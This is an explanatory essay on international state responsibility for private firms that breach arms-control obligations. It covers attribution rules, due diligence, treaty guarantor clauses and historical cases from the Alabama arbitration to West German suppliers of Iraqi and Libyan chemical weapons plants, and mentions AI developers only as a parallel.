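# State responsibility for private firms that breach international limits, from weapons suppliers to AI developers

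## How a private firm's act becomes a state's responsibility

State responsibility is the set of rules in international law that determine when a state has broken one of its obligations and what it then owes. The rules matter to arms control because governments promise not to spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but private companies make and export much of the equipment that a weapons programme needs. Much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning it has civilian as well as military uses. A company that ships a forbidden item has not broken the treaty, because it is not a party to it. Its home state, where it has its legal seat or main operations, is a party but can argue that the government shipped nothing. The same gap now exists for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments make the international commitments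 but firms build the systems.

The standard statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of jurists that drafts international law for the United Nations General Assembly. Its Articles are not a treaty. According to an editor's note to the Commission's 2001 report, the General Assembly "took note" of them in December 2001, a much weaker act than adopting a convention. Their authority rests on the cases and state practice behind them. It is uneven, since the drafters described the work as part codification and part "progressive development", which means drafting rules that practice has not yet settled.

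Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it, meaning that international law treats the conduct as the state's own, and breaches an obligation that binds the state at the time. Neither intent to harm nor damage to another state is generally required, though a particular treaty may require either. The Articles contain no arms control duties. They set out what follows when a state breaches a duty under a treaty or customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A claim against a state therefore has to start by identifying such a duty.

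Suppose a firm in state A makes rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope usable in reactors and bombs. The firm sends a crate of rotors to state B through a port in state C. A and C have both joined an imaginary treaty with two clauses. One forbids each party to supply B with enrichment equipment. The other requires each party to take reasonable steps to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Real treaties differ in ways that can change which states are responsible.

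A cannot plead that its own law allowed the export, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is wrongful. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations period, rejected this kind of defence in 1923, when Germany cited its neutrality orders as a reason for closing the Kiel Canal to the steamship *Wimbledon*.

### When the firm's act counts as the state's own

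As a general rule, A is not responsible for what a private firm does. The International Law Commission observed that international law could, in theory, attribute to a state the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality or incorporation. It does not, in order to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The firm's registration in A is therefore not enough to make A responsible for the shipment. Apart from special undertakings, the exceptions form a closed list, and whoever accuses A has to show that the shipment falls within one of them.

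The clearest exception covers state organs (Article 4), such as ministries, courts, armed forces, provincial governments and the police. The organ's rank and the commercial character of the act make no difference. If A's defence ministry sells the rotors, the sale counts as A's own act.

A government usually takes some action of its own in a private shipment. Most states with an arms industry have some form of export control, under which certain goods may leave only with a licence. If A's licensing office approves the crate, the firm's sale remains private, but the approval is an act of A. So is informal "guidance" from officials to industry, which the International Law Commission treated as clearly attributable to the state. Whether the approval is also a breach depends on the treaty. Under the imaginary treaty, A would have to explain how it could license the rotors and still have taken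 reasonable steps to stop them.

A is still responsible if the official broke the rules. Article 7 attributes to the state the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so long as they act in an official capacity, which includes taking a bribe for an official act. In the leading decision, the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means that it gave them. The same reasoning covers a licensing officer who sells a permit, but probably not one who helps the firm pack crates as a private weekend job.

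Article 5 covers private companies only if the law has delegated public powers to them. The drafters' examples include security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company's use of its police powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. An export licence does not delegate public powers. The International Law Commission wrote that the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and that permission given as part of general regulation is not enough. If A's law empowered the firm to inspect and certify other companies' cargo, a false certificate would be A's act, but the firm's own sale to B would still be private.

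Article 8 is the most important exception for weapons suppliers. It attributes private conduct to a state when a person or group in fact acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of," that state. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to relate to the conduct that broke the rule. If A's intelligence service tells the firm to send the crate, the shipment is attributed to A. If the service asks it to send medical equipment and the firm adds the rotors on its own initiative, A is probably not responsible for the rotors, because a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders is not generally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully.

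Owning a company is not usually enough to make a state responsible for what the company does. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up after the 1979 revolution, declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that Iran used its shareholding to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where the evidence showed that the government had used its ownership to obtain a particular result. A state also cannot rely on a company's separate legal identity when the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. A front company set up to hide the real buyer or seller may fit that description, although the accuser still needs evidence of who is behind it.

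### How much control is enough

A state's instructions to a firm leave simple evidence, if anyone can find it. Control is a matter of degree, and two international courts have applied different tests for it.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, considered the contras, rebels whom the United States paid and supplied. The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that this dependence made everything the contras did an American act. It held the United States responsible for its own support, and for particular acts in which it had taken part or given directions. To make the United States responsible for the rebels' other violations, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. Heavy subsidies and general control over a dependent force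 were not enough.

Thirteen years later, the Appeals Chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower threshold in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb defendant. It saw no reason why international law should always require a high one. The state needed only "overall control" over the armed forces in question, which meant helping to plan and supervise their military operations in addition to financing and equipping them. The Chamber did not require proof that the state controlled each operation.

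The International Law Commission played down the conflict, reasoning that the tribunal tried individuals rather than states and needed its test to decide which rules of war applied. The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer the tribunal, which had criticised the ICJ's approach as a matter of state responsibility law. The ICJ kept the effective control test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, and that has been the test to satisfy in suits between states.

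The choice of test could decide whether A is responsible for the crate of rotors. Suppose A funds the firm, buys most of its output and has two officials on its board. Under *Nicaragua* these facts are not enough. The accuser has to connect the government to this shipment, and most of the evidence for that is in the accused government's files. Under *Tadić* it might be enough that the officials helped to plan and supervise the firm's foreign sales as a whole. But the Appeals Chamber framed overall control for armed forces under a military structure, and extending it to a trading company would need an argument that the judgment does not supply.

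A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the event. Article 11 attributes to a state conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, a rule modelled on the ICJ's 1980 judgment on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. The Court treated the militants as private persons when they stormed the building. Ayatollah Khomeini and other organs of the Iranian state then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it to put pressure on the United States. The Court held that, from then on, the occupation of the embassy and the detention of the hostages were acts of Iran.

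A state can become responsible for a private firm's conduct by adopting it, but general approval is not enough. The International Law Commission noted that governments often express such approval without assuming responsibility, and it required that the state identify the conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own. A minister in A who calls the rotor firm a national champion has not met that requirement, but a government that learns of the crate, declares the sale to be its policy and orders the next consignment very likely has.

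### The state's own failure to prevent

If none of these exceptions applies, the shipment remains a private act, but A may still be responsible for what its officials failed to do. Those failures are easy to attribute to A, because a customs service or ministry is an organ of the state. Whether A breached an obligation then depends on what it was required to do.

This idea is older than the Articles. After gunmen on Greek soil killed members of an international commission marking out the border with Albania in 1923, a panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and try the criminal. Lawyers now call the duty to make reasonable efforts against harmful private acts due diligence. Its three elements are knowledge, capacity and reasonable effort.

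In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the United Kingdom sued Albania after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania knew or must have known of them and warned nobody. More generally, the Court said, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The "must have known" standard means that a court can infer knowledge even when a government pleads ignorance. For example, A's customs records might list the rotors by name, beside an address that A's own intelligence service has linked to B's enrichment plant. A court could then infer that A knew, even without a memorandum admitting it.

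A state's duty is limited to what it was in a position to do. Arbitrators have long excused governments for what rebels did in defiance of their authority, provided the government was not negligent in suppressing them. A company with a registered office, a bank account and a tax file is much easier to reach than a rebel army. C has a better excuse than A, because a sealed container may spend only one night on C's quay, and without a warning C may have neither the knowledge nor the time to open it. Once A's neighbour telephones C with the container number, C can no longer plead lack of knowledge or time.

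Reasonable effort is the hardest part to define. In the Tehran case, the ICJ found that Iran's authorities had failed to take appropriate steps when these were evidently needed, and held Iran responsible for the first phase of the seizure on that ground, before any question of adoption arose. It is harder to judge a government that passes an export law and employs six inspectors but misses an illegal shipment than one that does nothing. The International Law Commission's Articles set no general standard of diligence and leave the matter to the treaty or other rule that creates the duty. International courts have made the standard more specific in rulings since 2010.

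The *Bosnian Genocide* judgment shows that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act without being responsible for the act itself. Serbia violated its obligation to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). But the Court did not hold Serbia liable for committing the genocide, in which more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims died (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007).

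This kind of claim requires a duty to prevent the act. The *Corfu Channel* principle binds every state, even without a treaty, but it protects the rights of other states. Mines that sink a passing warship plainly violate those rights. If no treaty forbids selling metal tubes to a willing buyer, it is much less clear whose rights the sale violates. The case against A is therefore weak without the second clause of the imaginary treaty.

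The other limit concerns timing. On its text alone, Article 14 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. If C's customs officers seize the crate, B never receives the rotors, and on that reading A has not yet breached a duty to prevent the supply, however careless it was. By contrast, a state that promised to pass export controls and did not is in breach even if no crate ever leaves. This gives treaty drafters a strong reason to demand specific legislation as well as good results.

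### Treaties that make the state a guarantor

States can also agree to answer for private activity whether or not they were at fault. Under Article 55, special rules of this kind displace the general ones, and the textbook chapter *State responsibility* likewise observes that a "tailor-made" system of responsibility will generally prevail over the general one. The best-known such agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for national activities in space even when private bodies carry them out.

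The two clauses of the imaginary treaty could be replaced with a single sentence: each party answers for its companies' exports of enrichment equipment as if it had exported the equipment itself. A would then be in breach as soon as the firm delivered, even though A did not know and had an honest licensing office and six inspectors. C would not be responsible under that sentence because its companies exported nothing, so a treaty of this kind needs a separate provision on transit.

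A treaty might instead require A to pay for damage without treating anything as a breach. The International Law Commission kept such arrangements separate from state responsibility because the payment is then an ordinary obligation, and A does wrong only if it fails to pay.

### What the responsible state owes

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, which for A would mean getting the rotors back. Compensation covers damage that can be measured in money. Satisfaction is an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or an apology.

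These remedies suit a sunken ship better than the spread of weapons technology. B is unlikely to return the rotors. A neighbour, state D, feels less safe but would struggle to value that harm in money. If A's fault was a failure to prevent, D must also show that the failure caused the loss, and A might reply that B would have bought the same parts elsewhere. In this field, the duties to stop the breach and not repeat it probably matter more than the duty to pay compensation.

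More than one state may be responsible for the same wrongful act, and an injured state can bring a claim against each of them. If A's officials licensed the crate and C's officials let it through after a warning, D can bring claims against both. If B broke a treaty of its own by acquiring the parts, Article 16 can make A responsible for aiding it. The aid must come from the state, so the firm's sale alone is not enough, and A must have known the circumstances. The act must also be one that would be wrongful if A committed it, so Article 16 does not apply where A is free to enrich uranium and B is not.

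A state need not always prove that it was injured. Under Article 48, any party may invoke a breach of an obligation that protects the group's collective interest, but it can ask only for the act to stop, for guarantees against repetition, and for reparation to the state or others entitled to it.

If A refuses, an injured state such as D may take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts that become lawful because they respond to a wrong. For example, D might suspend a trade concession it owes A by treaty. D must first call on A to comply, notify it of the decision and offer to negotiate, although D may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate, must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must end when A complies. It is lawful only against a state that is responsible for the wrong. If D has mistaken a private sale for a government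 one, and A had made every reasonable effort to prevent it, D is itself in breach.

### Prosecutions and foreign sanctions

A court in A may convict the firm's director under A's export law. That settles the director's guilt in domestic law but not whether A broke its treaty, since the Articles deal only with the responsibility of states. The conviction can still count as evidence of A's diligence, because the League's jurists in 1923 expected a state to pursue and try the offender, among other things. An acquittal may mean only that A's statute had a gap, which could be the breach that D alleges.

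Company sanctions are penalties that a foreign government places on a named firm or person rather than on the home state. D may ban the rotor firm from its market as a matter of foreign policy, without accusing A of anything. Unless D has promised A to keep that market open, the ban breaks no obligation, so D does not need the justification that a countermeasure requires. It can act on intelligence that it would never show a court. The firm loses customers, but because D makes no claim against A, the ban does not require A to admit a breach, tighten its controls or compensate anyone.

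## From free private arms trade to the first treaty duties, 1872 to 1979

In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Great Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage that warships from private British yards had done. The ships served the Confederacy, the southern states that fought to leave the United States between 1861 and 1865. Confederate agents bought them in Britain, mostly at Liverpool, and their crews captured and burned American merchant ships. Britain had declared itself neutral in May 1861, and the American government argued that a neutral country should have stopped the warships. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871 the two governments gave the dispute to five arbitrators, one each from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil.

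They also agreed on the rules that the arbitrators would apply. Under Article VI, in Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)*, an online copy of the text, a neutral government had three duties:

- to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out, arming or equipping a vessel that it had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power, and to use the same diligence to stop such a vessel from leaving if someone there had specially adapted it for war;
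- not to let either side use its ports or waters as a base for naval operations, or to renew or increase its military supplies or recruit men;
- to exercise due diligence in its ports and waters, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent violations of these duties.

Britain signed while denying that the rules had been law when the ships sailed, and agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to act on them. The award is therefore better evidence of how to apply a duty of diligence than of what general international law required in the 1860s.

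The tribunal judged the British government by what its officials knew and did, not by whether the shipbuilders had acted on its behalf. According to the award, which Trans-Lex reproduces in full, neutrals owed diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for either side in the war. The care required depended on the danger to the victim, regardless of how carefully a government normally supervised shipping. A raider among unarmed merchant ships was very dangerous, so the arbitrators expected "all possible solicitude" from the British government. They were less strict about coal, which any steamship needed. Supplying it broke the rules only if special circumstances of time, person or place meant that the sale supported naval operations.

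The *Alabama*, which gave the case its name, was built at Liverpool as number 290. American diplomats warned the British government during her construction, but it ordered her detention too late for the order to be carried out. Two other vessels from Britain helped to arm her near Terceira in the Azores, and British colonial ports later admitted her several times when they could have seized her. All five arbitrators found against Britain on this ship, including the British appointee, Sir Alexander Cockburn, who did not sign the final award.

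The backers of the *Florida* used an early version of the front company, claiming that she was for the Italian government. *The Alabama Arbitration*, an older history of the case, recounts that the Italian consul at Liverpool said he knew nothing about her, and that the American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, told the foreign secretary in February 1862 that she was for the Confederacy. Adams later sat on the tribunal as the American arbitrator. A court at Nassau acquitted the ship, but the tribunal held by four votes to one that the acquittal did not relieve Britain of responsibility.

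The arbitrators did not hold Britain responsible for every ship its industry supplied. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found Britain not at fault up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible for the ship's actions after it left Melbourne, where the authorities had negligently let it take on recruits in secret. They unanimously cleared Britain over five other cruisers.

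British counsel tried to tie the duty to domestic law. They argued, in a text printed in the British official journal, The Gazette, that the government had to seize a ship only if it had evidence that British law would accept as reasonable ground for belief. The tribunal replied that Britain could not excuse a lack of diligence by pleading that its legal powers were insufficient. On this reasoning, a government whose statutes are too weak to stop a dangerous private act has to strengthen them.

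The arbitrators refused to compensate the United States for the cost of hunting the raiders or for shipowners' expected future earnings. They allowed interest and awarded a single sum, which the American secretary of state received in September 1873, according to an old history on the digital library Project Runeberg. The treaty confined the case to the acts of the ships, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether Britain should have stopped British merchants from selling the Confederacy rifles and powder.

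### What neutrals could let their firms sell

Governments answered the question about rifles in 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague adopted conventions on neutrality in land and naval war. Article 8 of the naval convention, in the National Security Archive's *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), kept the *Alabama* duty in similar words, requiring a neutral to prevent the fitting out or arming of any vessel it had reason to believe would fight a friendly power. But the drafters replaced "due diligence" with "the means at its disposal", which emphasizes what the neutral has available rather than the risk to the victim. They did not specify whether a government with a weak law could now plead that it lacked the means.

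Under Article 7 of the same convention, a neutral power had no duty to prevent the private export or transit of arms, ammunition or anything else of use to an army or fleet. The land war convention has an almost identical Article 7 (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, 1907). However, Article 6 of the naval convention forbade the neutral power itself to supply war material to a belligerent "directly or indirectly".

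Treating ships differently from shells has some logic. An armed cruiser can start fighting as soon as it leaves a neutral's harbour, which makes the port the starting point of an attack, while a crate of shells still has to reach an army. But this reasoning weakens as weapons become more destructive.

The conventions also made it awkward for a government to restrain its firms selectively. Under Article 9 of the land war convention, a neutral that restricted arms exports had to apply the restriction impartially to both sides, so a government that cut off only the side it regarded as the aggressor would have breached its neutrality. The rules also applied only in wartime and imposed no duty on a government whose companies armed a foreign state in peacetime.

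### Attempts to control private arms makers

The First World War made this freedom unpopular. While the United States was neutral, its firms sold the Allies hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of munitions. The members of the League of Nations agreed in its Covenant that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections". A 1925 convention on the arms trade would have required governments to license exports of weapons of war and publish figures on the trade, but it never came into force because too few states ratified it.

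In the United States, a Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated the munitions industry from 1934 to 1936. The committee suspected, among other things, that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the First World War. It did not prove this, but its hearings added to the pressure for legislation, and the Neutrality Act of 1935 required arms manufacturers and exporters to register with the government and obtain export licences. These controls were national, and a firm that evaded them answered to an American court.

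A state did have to pay for a private plant's conduct in this period, but the case concerned pollution, not arms. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the United States claimed against Canada for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged crops in Washington State (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982). The tribunal found no international decision on the same facts and relied mainly on US Supreme Court cases between American states. It concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada liable for the damage and set limits on the smelter's future emissions.

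This principle, like the *Corfu Channel* principle of a few years later, gives a government little ground to object to a weapons sale that the buyer wants, unless a treaty forbids it.

### Three treaties and three kinds of duty

Between 1967 and 1972 governments negotiated three treaties that dealt with private activity in different words. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, deals mainly with the conduct of states. In Article I, the nuclear powers it recognises undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. This undertaking covers transfers to private recipients but not transfers by private suppliers, and it does not bind industrial countries without nuclear weapons.

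Under Article III(2), every party undertakes "not to provide" a non-nuclear state with fissionable material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under international safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons. It is debatable whether a state "provides" what one of its companies sells. In *Nuclear Proliferation* (2009), an article on the regulation of corporations, Masters writes that the clause does not appear to cover private exports or dual-use technology, though he notes that some governments have interpreted it more broadly.

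The broader reading is more convincing where the government approved the sale, because a licence is an act of the state. If A's licensing office lets the centrifuge rotors go to an uninspected plant, A will struggle to argue that it did not provide them. It can argue this much more easily if the firm smuggled them out. Metal tubing with ordinary industrial uses probably falls outside the clause even if the licensing office knows about the export.

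The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closer to regulating private firms. Under Article IV, each party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. This plainly covers private laboratories. A party that has no law against making such weapons breaches the duty even if nobody makes one. But if a company secretly makes a weapon in a country with a sound law and competent police, the state is not automatically in breach. An accuser would have to identify a necessary measure that the government failed to take.

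Article IV also omits transfer from its list. Article III bans transfers, with each party undertaking not to transfer the forbidden items itself, "directly or indirectly". An accuser could argue that by tolerating a private export, a state transfers the goods indirectly, or that the exporter must have acquired or retained them first. Either argument is less straightforward than relying on an express duty to stop private exports.

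The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the oldest of the three and goes furthest. In Article VI the parties accept "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Under the usual reading, a private company's breach of the treaty in space is its state's breach, even if the state had good laws and applied them carefully. The other two treaties require the state to refrain from certain acts or to take measures, but do not treat the firm's conduct as the state's own.

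The text came almost verbatim from a Soviet draft, according to law professor Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The United States had no comparable clause in its own draft and accepted the Soviet one after a small change of wording. Soviet lawyers explained that each country could decide for itself whether to allow private companies into space, but that international relations in space should remain between states. A General Assembly declaration had already made states responsible for national space activities before 1967, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

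The concession probably exposed the American government to little risk at the time. Few private firms operated in space, and governments could easily require permits for rocket launches, which are hard to hide. Machine tools and chemicals, however, left the industrial countries every day in quantities too large for inspectors to track. A government that guaranteed the good behaviour of all its exporters would have taken on a much larger risk, which may be why the weapons treaties contain no such promise.

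Some lawyers dispute the usual reading. Curtis Schmeichel argued in 2010 that "national activities" means activities of the nation, so that Article VI covers a private mission only if the ordinary rules already attribute it to the state. But the same sentence of the article expressly includes non-governmental entities, and his reading would leave purely private missions largely outside the treaty's limits. Nelson considers both readings arguable but expects them to lead to similar results, because a state may not authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and must keep supervising the company after authorising it.

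### Paying for damage from space

Rules on responsibility for a breach do not settle who pays when a lawful launch causes damage. Governments addressed this in a separate agreement, the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971; text published by Japan's space agency, JAXA). The convention, which sets a two-step test for liability, opened for signature in March 1972 and came into force that September.

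A claimant first identifies the "launching State", which is any state that launches an object or procures the launch, or any state whose territory or facility is used for it. A single launch can have several launching states, and the victim may demand full compensation from any of them. If a private company launches from a state's territory, that state is a launching state regardless of who owns the satellite.

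Whether fault matters depends on where the damage occurs. For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", so the claimant need not prove fault. For damage to another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state is liable only if it, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault. A launching state can escape absolute liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose, but not if the launching state's own activity broke international law. The convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals.

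Claims go through diplomatic channels. If the governments have not settled after a year, either can demand a commission of three members. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that, and otherwise it is a recommendation.

Canada was the first state to claim against another for damage from a falling space object, as Schwartz and Berlin record. *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were lethally radioactive. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it and had then answered its questions late and incompletely. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered an estimated 0.1 percent of the power source, according to the Canadian government account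 *COSMOS 954*.

The operation cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, but Canada claimed only 6,041,174.70, leaving out staff and equipment costs it would have had anyway. Its statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), relied mainly on absolute liability. The convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and nobody had been hurt. Canada therefore argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. It also argued that the satellite's mere entry had violated its sovereignty, which Schwartz and Berlin thought was an extremely weak argument.

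In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars, about half the claim, in full settlement. It did not expressly acknowledge legal liability, and no commission ruled on what counted as damage. The case showed that a government could obtain money under the space rules without proving negligence. But because the Soviet state had launched the satellite itself, the case did not test whether a state would pay as readily for a private company's satellite.

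### Suppliers and national licensing

No comparable arrangement existed for exporters of weapons technology. After India, a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. A separate body, the Zangger Committee, listed the equipment its members thought the treaty's Article III(2) covered. Masters points out that neither body created new legal obligations, and that the suppliers' guidelines took effect only when a government wrote them into its own law.

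By 1979 governments that exported nuclear technology therefore regulated private suppliers through national licensing. A company might need a permit and might face prosecution if it shipped without one, but its offence was against its own country's export law. The suppliers' guidelines did not cover dual-use goods until the early 1990s. Before then, a machine tool that could make centrifuge parts needed a permit only if the exporting country's own rules required one.

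## West German suppliers to Libya and Iraq in the 1980s

Until August 1984, West Germany's rules for chemical plants covered only equipment that the maker had "specially constructed" to produce poison gas. Most of what a gas programme buys fell outside that description. Nerve agents and many insecticides are organophosphorus compounds, and a factory for either needs corrosion-resistant reactors, pumps and piping. A firm could therefore sell a foreign government a pesticide factory without official permission, and the buyer could start making gas with it.

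### Samarra

Iraq equipped its main chemical weapons complex, near Samarra, partly with purchases from West German firms. It ran the site under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production, and the goods were exported as pesticide equipment. The suppliers included Karl Kolb (based near Frankfurt), its subsidiary Pilot Plant, and Water Engineering Trading of Hamburg. Members of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, later moved for a committee of inquiry, alleging that West German firms had designed, made and installed essential parts of the Samarra factory.

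In March 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, UN specialists confirmed that aircraft had dropped mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun on Iranian positions. The West German government may have heard about the suppliers before then. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, a speech to the US Senate, Jesse Helms (1989) said he had recently learned of a November 1983 American diplomatic note about German firms and Iraq.

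The West German government changed its export rules in 1984, according to its report to parliament on the Libyan affair, *Bericht der Bundesregierung an den Deutschen Bundestag über eine mögliche Beteiligung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1989). From May, exporters needed a licence for the main chemicals that could be used to make poison gas. From August, they also needed one for any plant or part "suitable" for making organophosphorus compounds, mustard gas or other highly toxic substances, even if it had been designed for another purpose.

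Prosecutors in Darmstadt investigated the exports to Iraq, and the government reported their progress to parliament in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht über den Stand der staatsanwaltschaftlichen Ermittlungen wegen des Verdachts illegaler Ausfuhren* (1988). Their case was difficult because, for anything exported before August 1984, they had to prove that the firm had specially constructed it for poison gas. When executives of the three companies were about to go on trial, the news agency JTA reported in *Three German Firms to Go on Trial for Helping Iraq* that the accused were prepared to admit lesser charges to avoid severe penalties, but a prosecution spokesman said there had been no deal. As late as 2015, the German government told parliament that it had a strong interest in finding out whether German companies had unlawfully exported goods that Syria, Iraq or other countries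 used to make chemical weapons (Deutscher Bundestag, 2015).

### The Pharma 150 project

The August 1984 rule applied to hardware, so a company could still send the drawings and instructions for a chemical plant to any country outside the Eastern bloc without a licence. Three months later Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical firm in Lahr, signed a contract to sell drawings and instructions of this kind to the Pen Tsao-Materia-Medica-Center of Hong Kong for 32.4 million marks. On paper, the plant would make fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients. The project was called Pharma 150, and its real site was Rabta, in the desert south of Tripoli.

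Pen Tsao was a front company. Time's *West Germany the Wages of Death* reported that Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who ran Imhausen-Chemie, had set up a dummy firm in Hong Kong, and put the contract at 150 million dollars and his profit at 12 million. The difference between the two prices suggests that the Pen Tsao contract covered only part of the work.

In November 1988 the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, worked out how Imhausen's plant parts reached Libya. The company consigned them to Pen Tsao and hired a Belgian carrier, and somebody changed the papers and the destination while the cargo was at sea. Customs investigators could not confirm this at the time, but in January 1989 they found a telex from an Antwerp forwarding agent about a shipment of thiodiglycol, a raw material for mustard gas, from Hong Kong to Libya.

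Several other firms took part. Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born businessman based in London, ran IBI, which reportedly coordinated the sale of millions of dollars' worth of materials to the plant (Los Angeles Times 1989, on the Frankfurt proceedings against IBI). The BND found that IBI's Frankfurt office had handled the payments and bought even the small parts. GfA, an Imhausen subsidiary in Bochum, was to provide the control system. Members of the Bundestag also asked the government, in a printed question, about a magazine report that Siemens had supplied measuring and control equipment.

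The most awkward case for Bonn was Salzgitter, a state-owned steel and engineering group. Its subsidiary Salzgitter Industriebau designed pipework and electrical systems for Pharma 150 and earned about 8 million marks. The managers said they had always believed the site was in Hong Kong. At the end of January 1989, the group's auditors found a February 1985 letter from Imhausen with an attached telex that included the word "rabta" or "rasta" among the technical details. The board thought the five employees on the project had overlooked the word or taken it for the name of an electrical substation. Salzgitter engineers then inspected the factory in Hong Kong and found that it did not match the company's designs.

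The magazine Stern claimed that Salzgitter's subsidiary had known from the start what the plant was for (Los Angeles Times, *German Firm Reportedly Knew Libya Toxic Gas Plan*, 1989). Hippenstiel-Imhausen later told his judges that Salzgitter had been deeply involved in shipping equipment and substances to Rabta (JTA, *West German Admits He Helped Libya with Plant*), although he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

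The drawings that customs officers seized gave stronger evidence about the plant itself. BND analysts noted airtight doors and windows, gas-tight walls between the production area and the control room, and pipes with unusually strong linings. The designers had planned the plant together with a metalworking factory whose products included hollow casings, probably for shells and bombs. The boxes for the company's name on the Pharma 150 drawings were empty.

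### What officials knew

The BND first reported in April 1980 that Libya was said to be developing a poison gas plant with help from unnamed East and West German specialists. It added that the plant might be an ordinary chemical factory and ruled out knowing involvement by any German company.

The embassy in Moscow sent a much better warning on 5 July 1985. It passed on a tip that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project, that a German state-owned group was involved, and that the real destination might be Libya. The tip was correct, but the diplomats called it conjecture and asked for the greatest discretion. Officials in Bonn checked with the licensing office and learned that Imhausen had not applied for any export licences. This could not clear Imhausen, because a firm hiding an export does not apply for a licence. The BND replied that many German firms could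 build such a plant, and that the customer's request for glass pipes, which had made the source suspicious, was no sign of gas production. The government's chronology records no further action on the tip.

By August 1987 the BND had satellite pictures of Rabta and was almost sure that the site was a poison gas plant. In January 1988 the agency still believed that no West German firm had helped to build the plant, and named Japanese, Koreans, Poles and East Germans as the main participants.

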